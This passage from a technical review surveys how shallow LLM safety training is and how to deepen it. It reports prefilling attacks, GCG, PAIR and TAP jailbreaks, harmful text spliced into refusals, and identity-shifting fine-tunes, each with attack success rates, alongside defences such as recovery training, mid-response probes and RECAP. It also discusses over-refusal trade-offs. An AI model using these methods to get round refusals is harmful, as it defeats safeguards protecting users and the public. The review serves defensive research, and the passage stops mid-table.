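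On AdvBench, opening a response with 25 harmful tokens cut the refusal rate of ordinary models from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from the same year, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, and this fell to between 0% and 15% with longer openings.

With 500 tokens supplied, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused between 0.0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the test set. After recovery training it refused 47.0% of requests on HEx-PHI, 56.0% on JailbreakBench, 58.1% on AdvBench and 61.3% on StrongREJECT.

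In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Gemma model given deeper training refused about 90% of the time when the opening was 100 tokens long, the longest used in this kind of training, and about half the time at 500 tokens. The model must therefore have learned something more general than to refuse at the positions it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training merely moves the point of failure further into the response, but these results support a milder conclusion. A 50% refusal rate still offers little protection against an attacker who can try again with a different opening.

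The 50-token window also makes the results harder to interpret. If a model were equally likely to refuse at every token, a 50% refusal rate over 50 tokens would mean it had only a 0.1% chance of writing 500 more tokens without refusing. But if refusals come mainly where the supplied text ends, a longer window would include few more.

### Suffixes and reworded requests

On 50 AdvBench requests, Zhang and colleagues found that recovery training reduced the attack success rate of GCG suffixes from 72% to 34% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 56% to 18% on Gemma-2-9B. On JailbreakBench, the rate fell from 68% to 29% for Llama and from 55% to 26% for Gemma.

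The 34% for Llama-2 is well above the 19.0% that Qi and colleagues measured on AdvBench and the 1.6% that Bach and colleagues reported. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Zhang and colleagues counted any attack that didn't trigger a refusal as successful, so an incoherent answer could count.

They also tried two attacks, PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request. Recovery training reduced the ASR of TAP from 40% to 6% on Llama-2, but only from 88% to 78% on Gemma. It had also brought no improvement against AutoDAN on Gemma.

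### Restarting the assistant's turn

Chat software marks the start of each turn with special tokens, and those just before the model's answer are called the assistant header. In ordinary safety training, refusals come directly after this header. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the header again partway through a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, even though the harmful text is still in its context.

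Their method uses this effect to check the response periodically. After every 100 tokens, for example, the software makes a temporary copy of the response and adds the assistant header to the end of it. It reuses the model's earlier calculations, so it doesn't have to process the whole response again.

In the first version of the method, called rethinking, the model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software sends the refusal to the user and ends the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original response continues. This version needs no training, but it works only if the model tends to refuse after the header.

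The second version replaces the trial continuation with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden state h, meaning its activations for one token at one layer. The probe estimates the probability that the response is harmful as

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe uses one header token at layer 15. If the estimate is high enough, the software stops the response.

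Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 harmless answers and 10,000 harmful ones. They added the header every 25 tokens up to token 500, which gave 600,000 training examples. On separate validation answers, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate, whereas labelling every answer harmless would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Probes that used the last token of the answer instead of the header were consistently less accurate.

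The hidden states for harmful and harmless answers overlapped near the start of a response and became easier to separate as the response grew longer. A check partway through the response can therefore catch harmful answers that a check on the prompt alone would miss.

### How well the checks work

The table compares several defences on Gemma-2-9B. The first column of results gives the range over the four sets of harmful requests, and the second gives the refusal rate on the harmless questions in XSTest. Granite Guardian, a separate classifier from IBM, takes the request and the response as input.

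| Defence | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |

The last four XSTest figures count only the answers that each check would have stopped, not the refusals that Gemma writes by itself. A user of Gemma with the linear probe would therefore still face the model's own 14.0% refusal rate, to which the probe adds very little. The probe also stopped at most 1.8% of answers on each of seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

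The probe's near-perfect results on long prefills probably overstate how well it would detect other harmful text. Its harmful training answers came from the same altered GPT model as the test prefills, while its harmless ones came from other sources, so it may have learned partly to recognise that model's style.

Prompt-based attacks are a better test because the model under attack writes the harmful text itself. The next table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench across GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, with a check every 25 tokens.

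| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Linear probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe worked well here too, so it can't be relying only on the style of the altered GPT model. Attacks succeeded less often with Granite Guardian on four of the five models, but it also stopped more harmless answers. Rethinking was much weaker on Qwen and Ministral, probably because these models refuse less reliably after the header.

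The probe becomes less reliable after benign fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma further on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, AutoDAN's ASR with the probe in place rose from 2% to 34% after 100 steps and 50% after 500. Using the original weights for the check reduced these rates to 16% and 38%. On 100-token prefills, the probe still stopped more than 99% of responses after 1,000 steps, which again suggests that the prefills are an easy test for it. Recovery training did worse on those prefills, with refusals falling from 90% to 10% after only 50 steps.

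### What the checks cost and who must run them

For models with about 8 billion parameters, a probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 MB of memory, however long the response is. A separate classifier of similar size takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB for a response of 10,000 tokens. Running the probe every 100 tokens over a response of that length takes 100 checks, or about 2.5 seconds in total.

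Rethinking takes more compute, because each check can produce 20 tokens that the user never sees. Checking every 100 tokens can increase the number of tokens the model writes by as much as 20%, and checking every 25 tokens by as much as 80%. Checking less often takes less compute but lets more harmful text reach the user before the response stops.

Both versions work only if the operator controls how the model generates text. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave the checks out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The probe also needs access to hidden states, which some commercial providers don't give their customers, although those providers could run the probe themselves.

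Rethinking can work without that access. For Claude Sonnet 4, Zhang and colleagues imitated the inserted header by adding an assistant message after the harmful text. This restored the refusal rate to at least 90% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. Providers that let customers write the start of an answer could run a similar check themselves.

### Combining checks with trained refusals

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines recovery training with checks before and during generation. A classifier sorts requests into harmful, harmless and uncertain. The system refuses the harmful ones immediately and sends those that seem harmless to a copy of the model that has had recovery training. For uncertain requests, it compares the next-token probabilities of the original model and the copy at each step. If they differ too much, it uses the copy's preferred token. Otherwise, it mixes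 the two distributions.

The table gives ASRs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI with harmful openings of three lengths.

| Defence | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Full SafeThinker system | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Recovery-trained copy alone | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The full system protected slightly less well against prefilling than recovery training alone, but the added parts were more useful against some prompt-based attacks. An attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes had a success rate of 6.6% against the copy alone and 0.0% against the full system.

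Fang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the system protects the whole response. But they trained the copy on openings of up to 100 tokens and tested it only up to 40, so the results don't show whether the protection holds for longer openings. The experiment does show why checks need to continue past the opening. SafeDecoding, an earlier defence that changes token probabilities only near the start of the answer, had an ASR of more than 80% after 20 harmful tokens.

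*ShallowDefend* measures depth from a different starting point, because its models write an assessment of the request and an explicit decision before they reply. To test depth, the researchers set the decision to "refuse", supplied the first k tokens of a harmful reply and let the model continue. They used the final turns of 104 conversations held out from training.

With no harmful text after the forced decision, even untrained models only prompted to use this format always replied safely, but a handful of harmful tokens removed most of that safety. Training made Llama-3.1-8B much more resistant, though its protection declined gradually as the harmful text grew longer. Training made little difference for Qwen3-8B, and the trained and untrained models behaved alike after longer harmful text. *ShallowDefend* assumes that attackers control only the user's messages, so it is not meant to defend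 against prefilling.

### Harmful text inside a refusal

Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text placed partway through a refusal can redirect the model into a harmful answer. On HEx-PHI, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. As few as ten harmful tokens could be enough. This fits their theory that models tend to continue whatever kind of text has just begun.

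They propose a form of adversarial training, in which the model practises on the cases it currently handles worst. For each harmful request, the procedure picks 32 random positions in a refusal, cuts the refusal at each one and adds 50 tokens of a harmful answer. It then scores each resulting text τ:

Φ(τ) = (1/n) ln π(h′ | τ) − max (1/|r′|) ln π(r′ | τ)

Here h′ is the next n tokens of the harmful answer, and r′ is one of four short phrases that would restart the refusal. The maximum is over those four phrases. If the typical token probability is 0.6 for the harmful answer and 0.05 for the most likely refusal phrase, then Φ is ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5. A high score means the model is much more likely to continue the harmful answer than to refuse again.

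The procedure selects the text with the highest score and trains the model to write the refusal from there. Because the scores depend on the current weights, the hardest position can change as the model improves. The other half of the objective trains the model to give ordinary answers to harmless requests.

Lyu and colleagues compared this method with two other kinds of additional training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives attack success rates for 25 and 100 harmful tokens, averaged over three runs.

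| Additional training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Worst-case insertion | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The first row gives a comparison missing from the original work on recovery examples. More training on plain refusals left the model very vulnerable to prefilling, so the improvement from recovery examples must come from their harmful openings.

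Worst-case insertion training gave much better protection inside a refusal and roughly the same protection at the start. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. On Gemma-2-9B, though, it was less effective against plain prefilling than training on harmful openings, with attack success rates of 13.8% to 29.2% compared with 7.1% to 22.6%.

The comparison may be unfair to recovery training. Lyu and colleagues used harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length and included plain refusals. Qi and colleagues' model had an attack success rate of only 4.5% with 80 harmful tokens.

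Insertion training also reduced the ASR of GCG suffixes on Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests, and the ASR of PAIR from 7.5% to 1.0%. Those tests compared it only with the original model, so they don't show whether it protects against suffixes better than recovery examples do.

### Is depth the right measure?

Lyu and colleagues argue that making refusals deeper is not enough, because a model should be able to recover wherever harmful text appears. In their experiment, attacks on the model trained on harmful openings succeeded 3.8% of the time with 25 harmful tokens at the start of the response and 18.4% of the time with the same number inside a refusal. Depth could explain part of this difference, since text inside a refusal is also further from the start of the response.

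The model with insertion training provides stronger evidence that depth is not the only factor. Its ASR with 100 harmful tokens was 21.2% when they came at the start of the response, but only 5.9% when they came inside a refusal, even though they then ended further into the response. If only depth mattered, the second rate should have been at least as high as the first. The test's similarity to the training examples also seems to matter, and the earlier part of the refusal may help the model return to refusing.

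Information about harmfulness also seems to last much further into a response than refusal does, and a single number for depth can hide this difference. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma model almost never refused, but a probe could still classify its hidden states almost perfectly. That accuracy may be partly due to the similarity between the probe's training and test data.

Depth also doesn't measure how much harm a refusal prevents. In a prefilling attack, the attacker already has the supplied text, so a refusal after 500 tokens can still withhold everything the model would have added. If a suffix has led the model to write those 500 tokens itself, the same refusal may come too late. A more useful measure would be how much new harmful text a model writes before it stops, tested with harmful passages of different lengths and positions.

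## Does deeper safety training work for models that reason before they answer?

Deeper safety training can work for models that write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. The method with the most detailed results, RECAP, starts the model's reasoning with a flawed line of thought and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway. Without this kind of training, reasoning seems to add little protection, because models tend to continue a line of thought once it has begun.

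### What changes when reasoning comes first

If x is the request, t the chain of thought and y the answer, the probability of the whole response is

π(t, y | x) = π(t | x) · π(y | x, t)

A reasoning model's first tokens are part of its reasoning, and they are rarely a refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses to harmful requests from two small reasoning models. Nearly all began with a word like "Okay", even when the model later refused. For these models, *a*, the probability defined earlier of opening without a refusal, is therefore close to 1 even without an attack. Their safety depends almost entirely on *b*, the probability that a response with such an opening turns out harmful.

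An attacker also has more places to intervene. Someone who controls the model's output can write the start of the reasoning, all of it, or the start of the answer. (Struppek and colleagues found that some reasoning models resist generic prefills but not versions tailored to the model.)

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested how readily models follow another model's reasoning. Most were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning open Llama and Qwen models on text from its large reasoning model R1. The researchers supplied the first 200 words of reasoning from either the least safe or the safest R1-Distill model and had other models continue from there. The table gives the share of the 313 StrongREJECT requests that received a safe answer, according to GPT-4o.

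| Model | Its own reasoning | Start from the least safe model | Start from the safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model was the safest of the R1-Distill family, yet it lost half its safety when it continued from the weakest model's reasoning. Qwen3-4B became less safe with either start, presumably because both came from less safe models. The 32B model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems also fell, from 89.8% to 82.8%, when it continued from the weakest model's work. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that base models continue a refusal or a harmful answer once either has begun.

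### How RECAP rewards recovery

RECAP, short for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling, supplies the harmful openings that an aligned model rarely samples during reinforcement learning.

The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models may wrongly refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, or about a fifth of all prompts, the reasoning starts with 500 words that lead in the wrong direction. For harmful requests, a weakly aligned model writes these words, which lean towards helping. For harmless ones, a version of that model trained to be overcautious writes them, and they lean towards refusing.

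The model then writes the rest of the reasoning and an answer, and only the answer earns a reward:

| Prompt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful request | A continuous safety score from Granite Guardian |
| Harmless request | 0 for a refusal, 0.5 if unclear, 1 for helping, as judged by a Llama model |
| Maths problem | Depends on whether the answer is verifiably correct |

The training algorithm, DAPO, samples 16 responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. Response i, with reward Rᵢ, has the advantage

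Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose that four responses recover and earn 1, while the other twelve follow the flawed reasoning and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training maximises the average, over all tokens after the supplied text, of

min( ρ · Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · Aᵢ )

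where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.28, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability much further in one update. Tokens in successful recoveries become more probable, and tokens in failures become less so. As with recovery examples, the supplied text is outside the objective.

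Recovery examples give the model a written refusal to imitate, whereas in RECAP the model has to learn to recover without one. It must already recover sometimes when training starts, because DAPO discards a prompt when all 16 responses receive no reward. If the model recovered 5% of the time, about 56% of groups of 16 would contain at least one recovery.

### Safety, over-refusal and mathematics

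Peng and colleagues trained two R1-Distill models with RECAP and compared them with copies trained by ordinary DAPO on the same prompts but without the flawed reasoning. The table's figures come from the August 2026 version of their paper. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain harmful requests disguised by role play or other phrasing. The XSTest row gives the share of harmless questions that the model answered helpfully.

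| Test | Llama-8B: original | DAPO | RECAP | Qwen-14B: original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| StrongREJECT with flawed reasoning, safe | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Fortress, safe | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 57.9% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
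| XSTest, helpful | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| MATH-500, correct | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning already made the models refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. RECAP outperformed it under attack, including on the two sets of disguised requests, where nobody interfered with the reasoning. On Llama-8B, it also reduced the ASR of GCG suffixes from 29.0% to 11.9%. After RECAP, requests disguised as code still succeeded 15% to 21% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% after ordinary DAPO.

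Human raters also found the RECAP model safer. On 250 responses to StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak prompts, they rated 92.8% of the RECAP model's answers safe, compared with 82.0% of the DAPO model's.

The improvement in over-refusal is less certain because its size varied with the training setup. In the main experiment, ordinary DAPO lowered the Llama model's XSTest score to 78.0%, while RECAP scored 91.9%. When the safety reward was a simple pass or fail, ordinary DAPO scored 89.2% and RECAP scored 6.0 points higher. When the training data contained no maths, ordinary DAPO scored 90.4% and RECAP scored 1.6 points higher. The comparison without maths also used flawed reasoning only on harmful requests.

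RECAP did not visibly harm performance in mathematics. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the Llama model scored 70.0% both before and after RECAP, and 66.7% after DAPO, a difference of only one problem.

Further experiments on Llama-8B show that the supplied reasoning has to be flawed. When the researchers supplied safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no supplied reasoning, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing that reasoning. As the share of harmful requests that start with flawed reasoning rose from 25% to 75%, the WildJailbreak safety score rose from 67.2% to 85.8%, but at 100% it fell to 80.4%. Peng and colleagues think a model trained only on interrupted reasoning doesn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. XSTest scores fell steadily over the same range, from 96.0% to 89.8%.

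### When the reasoning is disturbed again

A model might recover from flawed reasoning once but follow it when someone reintroduces it. Peng and colleagues tested this by letting the model respond, putting the same flawed reasoning back into its context, and letting it respond again.

| Times the flawed reasoning appeared | DAPO, safe | RECAP, safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 98.1% |
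| 3 | 69.7% | 97.4% |

On 313 requests, the RECAP model's failures rose from four to eight, and the DAPO model's from 65 to 95. The recovery therefore held up well over three rounds, although the supplied text followed a fixed procedure and nobody optimised it against the RECAP model.

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the entire chain of thought with flawed reasoning, so that the model could write only the answer. After RECAP training, Llama-8B still answered 98.1% of requests safely and Qwen-14B 96.5%, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after DAPO. This is strong evidence of robustness, but reflecting more cannot fully explain it, because the models had no chance to reflect before answering. Some of the protection must lie in how they write the answer.

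When the models could continue the reasoning, they often corrected themselves late. Peng and colleagues found that when the model questioned its own reasoning, it first did so after the first quarter of the text it had written in 68.9% of cases. On WildJailbreak, with no supplied reasoning, the RECAP model questioned its own reasoning on 74.2% of requests and the DAPO model on 43.9%.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) criticises recovery training that relies on fixed reasoning from outside the model, and trains the model on unsafe reasoning it produces itself as it learns. The criticism seems to apply to RECAP, whose flawed reasoning is fixed and external. However, the source may not matter much, because a Qwen3-4B model scored almost the same whether the flawed reasoning used to train it came from a small Llama model or a Qwen model. *AdvChain* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning instead, on 800 examples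 that correct a drift towards harmful help and 200 that correct needless hesitation.

### Refusal signals along the chain of thought

RECAP's results show that models can recover late in their reasoning, but not why they normally fail to. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point of failure in the models' hidden states. They trained a linear probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, including R1-Distill models, the probe's estimate of how likely the model was to refuse rose, levelled off at about the value found in well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are mostly the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are safer, showed little or no drop.

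Yin and colleagues interpret this "refusal cliff" as the suppression of an existing intention to refuse. They traced it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the ASR below 10%. They also fine-tuned two R1-Distill models on the 700 examples with the steepest drops, out of 40,000. The ASR on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for Llama-8B and from 31.2% to 3.0% for Qwen-7B. Training on all 40,000 gave 2.5% and 1.0%. The comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so it's unclear how much the selection helped.

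The probe may have learned partly to detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because all the refusals in its training data came from AdvBench and all the ordinary answers came from general conversations. A high value in the middle of the reasoning would then mean that the model had recognised the topic, and it could still be planning to help.

Yang and colleagues found a drop at the start of the reasoning in some of the same models. They took directions associated with refusal from ordinary chat models and measured how strongly reasoning models from the same families expressed them. The signal was similar in both kinds of model while they read a harmful request, but in the reasoning models it fell sharply at the first token they wrote. Starting the reasoning with one safety-related word cut the ASR on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2%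 to 20.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The two results may not conflict, because the measurements differ. When a chat model refuses, it starts the refusal at its first token, while a reasoning model starts with something like "Okay". Activation along a direction tied to writing a refusal would therefore drop there even in a reasoning model that refuses later. The intervention is better evidence that the start matters. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) similarly reports that steering the first few reasoning steps greatly reduced the attack success rate, and that steering further into the reasoning added little.

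Changing only the start of the reasoning has limits. Yang and colleagues trained a single artificial token to open the reasoning, which lowered the Llama model's attack success rate to 2.2% on StrongREJECT but only to 25.3% under GCG suffixes. The token also raised the Qwen model's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 13.2% to 37.2%.

### Does reasoning itself supply depth?

If a model weighed a request throughout its reasoning, a bad start would matter less. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found some support for this. For each of 1,946 requests, they sampled five chains of thought and then five answers from each. The answers varied much less once the chain of thought was fixed, so the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

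How early the outcome settles seems to depend on the model. For each model, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 requests where different chains of thought led to different outcomes, and resampled the response after each sentence. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the result. For one request, two opening sentences with similar meanings led to average StrongREJECT scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

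These two models differ in their safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B by deliberative alignment, in which the model first learns to recall and reason about written safety policies and then receives rewards from a judge that takes safety into account. No safety-specific training is documented for the R1-Distill models, but their teacher, R1, had some, so they are only a rough substitute for models trained purely on mathematics and code. The models also differ in size, design and developer, so the contrast doesn't prove that reasoning about policies made the decision more gradual.

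Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical about reasoning in both kinds of model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%).

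A predictable outcome could still depend on the reasoning that follows. Ri and colleagues therefore cut chains of thought at several points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value when 95% of answers agree. This makes a late change of course look rare, but agreement between samples doesn't rule out later reasoning that pushes all of them in the same direction.

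Turning the reasoning off is a more direct test. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority outcome with and without reasoning, and reasoning didn't improve any model's handling of both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss tended to refuse more of both. Training on safety policies may therefore determine whether reasoning makes a model comply more or refuse more, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This training also doesn't protect against ordinary prefilling, which worked on gpt-oss models in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

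Further safety training often moved models along the same trade-off. Ri and colleagues tried six methods. One reduced Qwen3-8B's ASR from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another, which fine-tunes on reasoning written by other models, raised GPT-OSS-20B's ASR from 26.5% to 71.7%, so it seems to have undone much of the original safety training. They didn't test RECAP, whose reported gains in both safety and helpfulness come from different models and test sets.

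## How does the constrained fine-tuning objective protect refusals?

Fine-tuning can remove refusals within a few steps by making other opening words more probable. The constrained objective of Qi and colleagues weakens the training signal on a token once the model gives that token a much higher probability than the aligned model did, and it limits the first five tokens of an answer most strongly. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and 4.6% after constrained fine-tuning on the same number. Part of the protection comes from raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and on two harmless tasks the gradual increase alone works almost as well.

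### Why a few steps are enough

An aligned model assigns very low probabilities to the first tokens of a harmful answer. This is why losses and gradients were largest on those tokens when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples.

They also measured where the model changed. They let the fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI requests and computed its KL divergence from the aligned model at each token of its own answers. After only a few steps, the two models already differed sharply at the first tokens and much less at later ones. Over the same steps, the ASR rose quickly:

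| Training steps | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Each step used a batch of up to 64 examples, so the model had trained on each example at most four times by the sixth step.

Qi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning undoes safety training so easily because safety training mostly affects the opening of a response. In the earlier formula, a · b, fine-tuning would then only need to raise *a*, the probability of an opening that isn't a refusal.

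Fine-tuning also seems to raise *b*, the probability that such an answer is harmful. Before fine-tuning, a 40-token prefill, which sets *a* to 1, gave an ASR of 57.0% on the same model. If fine-tuning had changed only the opening, the ASR should have risen to at most about that level, but it reached 87.9%. The comparison is rough because the prefilled text came from another model and the system prompts may have differed.

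### Damage from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also found large gradients at the first tokens in harmless fine-tuning. They trained the same model on Samsum, a set of conversations to summarise, and on SQL Create Context, a set of questions to turn into database queries. After ten steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with Samsum and to 13.6% with SQL Create Context. After more than 600 steps, it was 25.5% with Samsum and 14.9% with SQL Create Context, so in both cases over 85% of the increase came in the first ten steps.

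Qi and colleagues hypothesise that instruction training makes a model very confident in friendly openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in these fine-tuning datasets start without one. Fine-tuning therefore makes large early updates to how the model predicts the opening tokens, which may also disturb the words that open a refusal. If so, smaller early updates should prevent most of the damage, and their later tests support this.

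Harmless data can do more damage than these two datasets did. *When Safety Routing Breaks (2026)* reports one setting in which full fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples led to an ASR of 83.0% on HEx-PHI. Using the 100 examples with the least gradient conflict, roughly those that pull the weights least against safety training, still led to an ASR of 54.2%. Removing the most damaging examples from a customer's data would therefore leave much of the problem, which is a reason to change the training itself.

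### Harmful answers after a refusal

Fine-tuning attacks can do more than change the opening of a response. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that restoring the opening often didn't restore the refusal.

Two fine-tuning attacks were compared, each using only ten training examples. One trains the model on harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, identity shifting, uses no harmful material and instead teaches the model that it is an assistant that always obeys. After either attack, about 75% of the model's answers to harmful requests received the judge's top harmfulness score.

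Leong and colleagues divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, opening with a refusal, and completing the refusal. To study recognition, they trained a probe at each layer to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In the aligned model, the probes worked well from about layer 14. After training on harmful examples, they became much less accurate beyond layer 19. After identity shifting, they worked as well as in the aligned model, so the model still represented the request as harmful but complied.

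Both attacks changed how responses began. Training on harmful examples lowered the average logit of "I" as the first token by 14.9 and raised that of "1", which often starts a numbered list, by 12.9. On these averages, the odds of "1" relative to "I" rose about a trillionfold (e²⁷·⁸). Identity shifting lowered the logits of refusal words by 3.9 on average, compared with 7.0 for training on harmful examples.

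For the final stage, Leong and colleagues supplied the start of a refusal that the aligned model had written and let the attacked models continue. They measured

normalised unsafe rate = unsafe answers after a refusal opening / unsafe answers with no opening supplied

Even after 50 tokens of refusal, this ratio stayed around 0.5. A model that gave unsafe answers to 90% of requests would still give them to about 45% after a refusal of that length. The results were worse for identity shifting than for training on harmful examples, and a safety-focused system prompt helped only a little.

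These models were less able to complete a refusal than the Llama-2-7B base model, which has no safety training. In the earlier results, the base model's ratio was only 0.03 with the opening "I apologize, but I cannot". The two studies used different judges and requests, but the gap is very large. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to abandon a refusal, which the base model rarely did.

The study covers one model and a small set of requests, so the ratio may differ for other models and requests. It still suggests a problem for any defence that protects only the opening of an answer, because the fine-tuned model might begin with a refusal and then help. Qi and colleagues judged complete answers, so their ASRs would include such cases.

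### The constrained objective

Let π be the model in training and π_aligned the reference model, here the original aligned model. For a request x and a training answer y, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · ln σ( βₜ · ln( π(yₜ | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎) / π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎) ) )

Here y₍ₜ₋₁₎ is the part of the answer before token t, σ is the logistic function, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The loss resembles DPO, but it needs only one answer per request, so it works on ordinary fine-tuning data.

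The difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a token is

Δₜ = ln π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎) − ln π(yₜ | x, y₍ₜ₋₁₎)

Each token then contributes (2/βₜ) · ln(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ)) to the loss. This simplifies when βₜ is very small or very large:

| Size of βₜ | Approximate loss for the token | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | (2/βₜ) · ln 2 + Δₜ | Cross-entropy plus a constant, as in ordinary fine-tuning |
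| Very large | 2 · max(Δₜ, 0) | No loss if the token is at least as probable as in the aligned model |

For values in between, the gradient is easier to interpret. It equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the weight

wₜ = 2σ(βₜΔₜ)

If r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the aligned model, the weight equals 2/(1 + r^βₜ). For a token whose probability has risen tenfold, Δₜ is −2.30, and the weight is 0.89 when βₜ is 0.1, 0.48 when it is 0.5, and 0.02 when it is 2.

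| Change in the token's probability | βₜ = 0.1 | βₜ = 0.5 | βₜ = 2 |
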